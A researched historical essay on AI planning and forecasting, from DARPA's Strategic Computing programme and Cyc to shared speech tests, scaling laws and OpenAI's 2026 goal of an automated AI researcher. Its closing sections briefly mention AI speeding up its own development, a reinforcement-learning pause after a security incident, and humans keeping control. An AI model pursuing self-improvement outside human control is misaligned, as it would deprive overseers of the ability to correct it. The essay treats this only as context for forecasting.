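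Kahn did not want to promise particular products. He compared this to asking Lewis and Clark, who explored the American West in the early 1800s, to describe what they would find before they set out, which was essentially Popper's argument about future knowledge. Cooper agreed that research was uncertain, but he knew that Congress would not pay for a vague "technology base". He wanted military applications with dates, partly to sell the plan and partly because he thought an application would guide the research in a useful direction. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had a new staff member, Lynn Conway, lead a rewrite of the plan.

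The version that DARPA published in October 1983 had three applications. The army would get an Autonomous Land Vehicle that could drive itself on reconnaissance missions, the air force a Pilot's Associate to advise pilots in flight, and the navy a battle management system to help commanders plan. The document contained both Kahn's pyramid and a set of dated timelines, although the two implied different ways of working. In the pyramid, applications followed from what researchers found to be possible, whereas in the timelines the applications determined what researchers had to discover.

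The plan was very specific about what the land vehicle would need. Its expert system would have about 6,500 rules and apply 7,000 of them a second, while existing systems applied 50 to 100. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, compared with 30 to 40 million on existing computers of the usual design. The required increase in speed was therefore between

10 billion ÷ 40 million = 250 times

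and

100 billion ÷ 30 million ≈ 3,300 times,

in a computer that took up no more than 15 cubic feet. These figures look like the 1971 specification for speech, but the speech group had chosen a target it thought feasible. A draft of the Strategic Computing plan admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", and nobody could say when those would come.

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but later withdrew its funding, and the historians never got all the records they wanted. But they interviewed most of the important people and quote their disagreements at length, so their book is much better evidence than DARPA's own publicity.

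### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experienced vision researchers how quickly a vehicle could progress. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and he settled for a slower schedule that they still considered too hard. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the vehicle and combine other people's research in it.

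The result was an eight-wheeled box about ten feet high, with a video camera and later a laser scanner that measured distances. In the first version, the computer repeated a short cycle:

1. It enhanced the colour image from the camera and looked for the edges of the road.
2. It calculated a series of points along the middle of the road.
3. It checked these against earlier ones and, if they looked unreliable, estimated a path from stored data.
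4. It compared the path with the vehicle's position and corrected the steering and speed.

The vehicle met its early milestones.

| Date | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a kilometre of fairly straight road, at least 75% of it by vision | Covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 86% of it by vision |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h and turn round | Passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
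| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h and reach 20 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h, and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |
| By 1993 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings; the plan's example was a 50-kilometre cross-country trip at up to 60 km/h | DARPA ended the project in April 1988 |

In the summer of 1987, a team from Hughes also got the vehicle to cross open country and choose its own route round gullies, bushes and rocks. Roland and Shiman describe this as the first time any autonomous vehicle had done so.

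The engineers met the milestones in the first three rows of the table with methods that worked only in narrow conditions, so these early results did not show that the project would succeed. Low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the road surface confused the vision system, as did shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt from other vehicles' tyres. One method of finding the road assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. Another worked on hills but not on bends, and a third worked on both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. Higher speeds also left the computer less time to process each metre of road. At 60 km/h the vehicle would cover about 17 metres a second, leaving roughly a seventeenth of the time per metre available in May 1985.

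On 6 November 1987, a day after the successful demonstration, DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained that it was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and planned to keep the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them used it. The army had shown little interest. One officer, apparently not realising that the vehicle was an experiment, complained that it was huge, slow and white and would be an easy target.

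DARPA organised a desert race for self-driving vehicles in 2005. Sebastian Thrun, whose team won, recalls in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) that five vehicles completed the course of more than 130 miles, whereas no entry had lasted 30 minutes the year before. He credits his team's win to machine learning. The vehicles had an easier task than the one in the 1983 plan, because the organisers gave them a detailed list of GPS coordinates to follow, but they still completed it 12 years later than DARPA had planned.

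### Why the parts did not connect

DARPA planned to develop all the layers of Strategic Computing together, but it started them in nearly the reverse of the order the plan required. Martin Marietta got its contract in August 1984 and had to demonstrate a vehicle the following May. The university and company researchers who were to supply better vision software signed their contracts between January 1985 and some time in 1986. The new parallel computers were not ready either. Martin Marietta therefore bought what was available, and it could not risk using experimental software because another demonstration was never more than a few months away.

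Practical obstacles made this worse. Martin Marietta's computers did not at first run Unix, the operating system that most academics used, and were not connected to the research network. Programs that different groups had written for different machines rarely worked together. DARPA asked Carnegie Mellon to combine the other vision groups' work in its own vehicle, Navlab, but the university's researchers found that software worked better when they wrote it themselves. They also concluded that no single vision program would suit every road. Two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, tried to build a general-purpose expert system that others could adapt to any task. They failed too, and programmers had to write systems specially for the applications.

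This kind of plan is riskier than the speech programme, in which one success among several teams was enough. Suppose that a vehicle needs four new components, and that each has a three in four chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, all four arrive on time with a probability of only

0.75⁴ ≈ 32%.

The figures are invented, but the land vehicle did need nearly every part to succeed, and to do so at about the same time.

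Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed "for want of connection". Management was part of the reason, since most of the programme's founders had left by the end of 1985 and their successors kept changing how they ran it. But better management could not have connected a general vision system that did not exist. Roland and Shiman also make this point when they compare the programme with the Apollo spacecraft, whose engineers already had the necessary technology or knew roughly how to get it.

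The other two applications help to separate these explanations. For the Pilot's Associate, two teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft combined five expert systems covering areas such as tactics and the state of the aircraft. In March 1988, according to the Good Science Project, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised on evasive action in a simulated flight, but took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flying. The developers expected faster computers to close that gap, and the air force was keen, but the system never entered service.

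Battle management did much better. The navy put early versions in its Pacific headquarters, gave them the same data as the operations staff, and told the developers what to improve. By 1987 one program could monitor the readiness of ships and help assign them, in 90 minutes instead of 15 hours. This kind of planning needed no machine vision, and expert systems were already fairly good at it. Roland and Shiman think such results support Kahn, because whether an application succeeded depended on whether the technology was ready. The navy's experience also partly supports Cooper, since an interested user guided the work from the start.

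### The cuts and the claimed successes

Money became scarce just as the contracts were getting under way. At the end of 1985 Congress passed a law requiring automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. The Reagan administration had asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing for 1986, but only $104 million was available once Congress had reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Carnegie Mellon built one Navlab vehicle instead of as many as five, and some applications never received their parallel computers. The cuts slowed the hardware, and some participants blame them for the programme's failures, but more money would not have produced a general vision system because nobody knew how to build one.

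Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI needed new ideas. He compared pursuing it with existing methods to rowing to the moon, which people could reach, but not by adding more rowers. Dreyfus had made a similar comparison to climbing a tree. Schwartz, who controlled the budget, cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and favoured parallel computers, which were improving quickly. DARPA gradually replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing.

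The programme's supporters can point to several successes. Work on speech recognition reached a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number Roberts had originally wanted by 1973. Work on understanding typed language also met or exceeded its targets. DARPA helped show that computers with thousands of processors were practical, although Thinking Machines, the company that made the best-known ones, later stopped making hardware. By autumn 1988 DARPA estimated that the programme had supported 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees. The Fifth Generation project has been defended on much the same grounds.

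People have said that DART, a program that planned the movement of military supplies, was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without giving supporting accounts. Even if this is true, it is better evidence for funding a wide range of research than for scheduling particular results, because DART was not one of the three applications in the 1983 plan.

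Brachman and colleagues, who worked on AI at DARPA, write that the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed" but prepared the way for decades of research on separate problems. Navlab supports their view. One of its successors drove on a highway at up to 62 miles an hour using neural networks, which the planners of Strategic Computing had largely disregarded.

### Cyc

After AM and EURISKO ran out of discoveries, Douglas Lenat decided that programs failed mainly because they contained so little knowledge. He thought that neither logic nor faster computers would be enough. He gave the example of a medical expert system that might diagnose measles in a rusty car, because it had rules about reddish spots but lacked the rule that cars don't catch diseases, which a specialist would never think of adding. Lenat therefore planned to write down the everyday knowledge that people take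 for granted, and in 1984 he started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which American companies had founded partly in response to Japan.

Lenat's team began with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopaedia. They were less interested in the facts in the articles than in what the writers had assumed readers already knew. An article about a king's death, for instance, does not mention that he stayed dead. The team wrote such knowledge in a formal language so that the program could draw conclusions from it. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum described the whole plan in three stages:

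1. People enter a broad base of common sense by hand.
2. Once the program knows enough to understand ordinary text, it learns faster by reading, and people mainly help with difficulties.
3. When it reaches the limits of what people know, it makes discoveries of its own.

They expected reading to overtake entry by hand in about the mid-1990s. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, which implies

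250,000 ÷ 350 ≈ 714 rules per person per year,

or about three each working day. Like Turing's labour estimate of 1950, this rested on a guess at the total, because nobody knew how much a program had to know before it could learn by reading.

By 1995 Lenat reported that his team had entered about a million rules in roughly 100 person-years. This was four times the planned number of rules with less than a third of the planned labour, but the project had still not reached the point where reading would replace manual entry. In 2025 Yuxi Liu, who wrote a long history of the project, put the totals after 40 years at 2,000 person-years and 30 million rules, 120 times Lenat's original estimate. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had achieved general intelligence.

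Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold systems to businesses and government agencies, so the knowledge had some practical use. In 2023 Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could show each step of its reasoning, while language models produced fluent statements that might be false. This is a reasonable case for combining the two methods, but it does not support the original forecast. Lenat was right that programs needed far more everyday knowledge, but language models learned it from text without anyone first entering it by hand.

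### Warnings and promises

Some researchers were already worried when the programmes were just beginning. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He thought expectations were too high and asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later: Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work, the Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, every start-up fails, and researchers rename their projects because no one will fund anything connected with AI. He called this an "AI winter".

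Events were milder than McDermott had warned, but he had identified the right risks. DARPA gave up on the land vehicle within four years, although it had driven successfully. Many companies that sold expert systems or specialised AI computers failed or shrank in the late 1980s, partly because ordinary workstations could do the same work. The Fifth Generation project continued to its planned end. McDermott's warning was not meant as a forecast, but it was more accurate than many of the forecasts because he considered what would happen if the promised results were late.

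Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said competition for funds had locked researchers into exaggeration. Hans Moravec gave a similar explanation of the trouble with DARPA in the 1970s. He said researchers had promised too much in their first proposals and delivered less, but felt they could not promise less the next time, so they promised more.

Competition can produce over-optimistic plans even when everyone is honest. Suppose five equally good teams each need ten years to reach a goal, but have to guess how long it will take. They estimate 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, so their average is right. If the sponsor chooses the team that promises the earliest result, the winner will finish four years late. Teams that notice that the shortest estimate wins have a reason to shorten their next one.

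In Strategic Computing, however, much of the pressure came from managers. The vision researchers gave Kelly cautious dates, and he made them more ambitious. Kahn did not want to promise applications, but Cooper insisted because he had to persuade Congress. The penalty for missing the targets was also small. DARPA abandoned the goal of machine intelligence without announcing it. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed the change in 1993, but Congress did not demand an explanation. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a formal review at the end of every project on this scale, so that an agency asking for a billion dollars knows someone will compare its results with its promises.

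## Shared tests and measured trends since 1986

Strategic Computing's speech work went better than its vision work, and DARPA organised the two differently. The contractors in the 1971 speech programme had chosen their own tasks and speakers, which made their results hard to compare. From about 1986 the agency used a *shared test*, in which competing groups are measured at regular intervals on the same data with the same scoring rule.

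Charles Wayne was a programme manager at DARPA from 1988 to 1992 and again from 2001 to 2005. According to a summary in AI Magazine (2020), an article he co-wrote credits DARPA's successes in speech and language to numerical targets, several years of steady funding and this "Common Task Method". Wayne is not a neutral source, but the error rates give his account some support.

### One round of testing

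The first shared task was to recognise questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A round of testing went roughly like this:

1. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory that built none of the competing systems, distributed recordings with correct transcripts. In one version of the task, each group got 600 sentences from each speaker, or about 30 minutes of speech, to train its program.
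2. The bureau then sent out new recordings without transcripts.
3. Each group ran its program on them and returned the text by a deadline.
4. The bureau compared every sentence with the correct one and counted the errors.
5. The groups met, saw one another's scores and explained their methods.
6. The old test recordings became practice material, and the bureau prepared new ones for the next round.

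The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the program got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the person actually said. Suppose someone says "show all ships near the gulf" and the program writes "show ships near to the golf". It has left out "all", added "to" and mistaken "gulf" for "golf", so its error rate is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%.

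Meaning was harder to score. In the 1989 *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems*, Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues complained that research on understanding language lacked rigorous evaluation because nobody had defined the correct output for every sentence. DARPA partly avoided this problem by choosing a task in which people asked about airline flights. Scorers could then check whether a system had retrieved the right flights from a database, without agreeing on a theory of meaning.

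A sponsor had good reasons to trust such results. The groups could not pick sentences that made their systems look good, as the Georgetown team had in 1954, and an official could see whether a method worked without understanding it. DARPA could also show its critics regular scores before a finished product existed.

### What the scores made predictable

One of the longest series comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers that Texas Instruments recorded for DARPA in the early 1990s. Natural conversation is much harder to recognise than spoken questions about ships.

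| Year | Group | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The test recordings changed between some of these years, so small differences mean little. Still, the error rate fell by an average of 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by only 6% a year over the next four years. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a rate of about 10% in 2004, a third below the actual figure. A forecast one or two years ahead would have missed by much less, so a sponsor could plan for the next score with some confidence.

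The scores did not indicate which method would come next. Most systems of the 1990s and 2000s used statistical models descended from James Baker's work on Dragon. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft reported that a neural network with many layers made about a third fewer errors than the standard method with the same training data. The switch to neural networks produced most of the improvement between 2004 and 2015.

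In 1989, Makhoul and colleagues put the word error rate of 1,000-word systems at 5–10% and thought a fivefold reduction in the error rate of large-vocabulary systems was likely within a decade. They also expected such systems to enter some everyday applications in that time. The forecast about everyday use came true in 1997, when Dragon Systems began selling its dictation program. The error-rate forecast is hard to check because DARPA's groups soon moved to harder material, such as newspaper articles and telephone calls. This problem is common with shared tests because researchers tend to abandon a test once they do well on it.

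### The objection to shared tests

In 1996 the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan published *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. They argued that a really new method usually does worse than a mature one at first, so researchers who must improve their score every year will keep refining the methods they already have.

An invented example shows how this happens. An established system has an error rate of 30%, and small adjustments reduce it by 2% a year. A new method starts at 36% but improves by 10% a year.

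| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established system | 30.0% | 29.4% | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| New method | 36.0% | 32.4% | 29.2% | 26.2% |

The new method is ahead by the third year, but a sponsor who drops the worst performer after one or two tests will already have dropped it.

Bourlard and Morgan's own work was arguably an example. They had been combining neural networks with the standard statistical method since about 1990, but their approach had not replaced it. The system that succeeded in 2011 used the same combination with deeper networks. This doesn't prove that the tests caused the delay, because the later system also needed faster computers. Once the new networks did better, the rest of the field adopted them within a few years, partly because of their test scores. The objection is therefore mainly a reason for sponsors to give some groups longer between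 tests.

### From data to scaling laws

Another way to predict a score is to work out how much more training data would help. Makhoul and colleagues looked at *triphones*, which are speech sounds together with the sounds on either side of them. With 50 basic sounds there are 50³ = 125,000 conceivable triphones, and a recogniser needs many examples of each one it is to recognise reliably. The 30 minutes of training speech contained about 18,000 triphones, of which 518 occurred only once. The chance that the next one would be new was therefore about

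518 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 3%.

I. J. Good, who forecast ultraintelligent machines, had published this kind of estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. It predicts how often something new will turn up, but not what it will be.

Modern language models have a similar regularity on a far larger scale. Their developers measure *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of ¼ gives a loss of 1.39. The model's score is its average loss over a large amount of text. An average of 1.39 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so its *perplexity* is four. Speech researchers used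 perplexity in the 1980s to compare how much choice different grammars allowed.

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates loss to the size of a model and the amount of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The researchers estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

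1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many of both, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

The second model takes about 100 times as much computing to train, and that halves the part of the loss above the floor. A company can test the formula on small models before it pays for a large one. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4, accurately predicting its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

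This is much better evidence than Simon and Newell had in 1957, but the formula contains no date. A forecaster still has to guess how fast companies will spend money and whether someone will find a better way to train models, which would change the constants. The formula also predicts loss, not abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale.

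### Forecasts of test scores for 2025

Forecasters can predict test scores directly, without first predicting loss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best results of 2025.

| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
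| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong. Some forecasters also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the result. Depending on the test, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, whereas all of Good's ranges for intelligent machines had been too narrow.

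The forecasters did worse outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. A test score can also overstate how useful a program is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed SWE-Bench Verified.

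People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as people who expected this to happen later. The accuracy of their predictions for the next year therefore did not show whose longer-term view was right.

### A trend that broke in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since 2022, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Two days later METR published an analysis of the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of 13 models had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is

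0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7 times as fast.

The new rate of improvement is seven times the old one. Anyone who had extended the line from 2022 to 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

The exact figure depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's estimates range from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The cause is also uncertain. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the slow period was the anomaly, and the rapid fall may not last.

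Other measures changed at different times, so a forecaster would have reached a different conclusion from each. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models trained this way appeared, a period when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When loss fell suddenly in 2026, two capability indices showed no matching change in trend.

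### Dated plans return

OpenAI has also gone back to setting dates for automated discovery. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

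Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied the AI company Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

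Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6 times

faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, lists tasks that are hard to automate and a shortage of computing power among the possible limits.

OpenAI's plan has the same aim as Good's 1962 proposal for a machine that designs its successor, and as the last stage of Lenat's plan for Cyc. Like Papert's 1966 vision memo, OpenAI's definition of a research intern is weak because it gives no success rate or fixed set of tasks. The 1971 speech specification was much stricter. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal, whereas ALPAC and Lighthill reviewed other people's work for the sponsors.

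The biggest difference is that OpenAI already has agents that write code and run experiments, and AI models have proved major theorems. The Dartmouth group had no program that could do research, and DARPA's land vehicle depended on a vision system that nobody knew how to build. OpenAI also publishes figures on how much its researchers use these agents, so outsiders can follow some of the progress before the deadline. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, much as Lenat did with EURISKO, and an automated researcher would presumably have to take over more of that work.

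The earlier planners generally wanted their machines as soon as possible. OpenAI writes that it does not necessarily want rapid self-improvement, and that it must go ahead only if humans keep control. It has already paused some reinforcement learning after a security incident. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, the research may have failed, or the company may have decided to wait.
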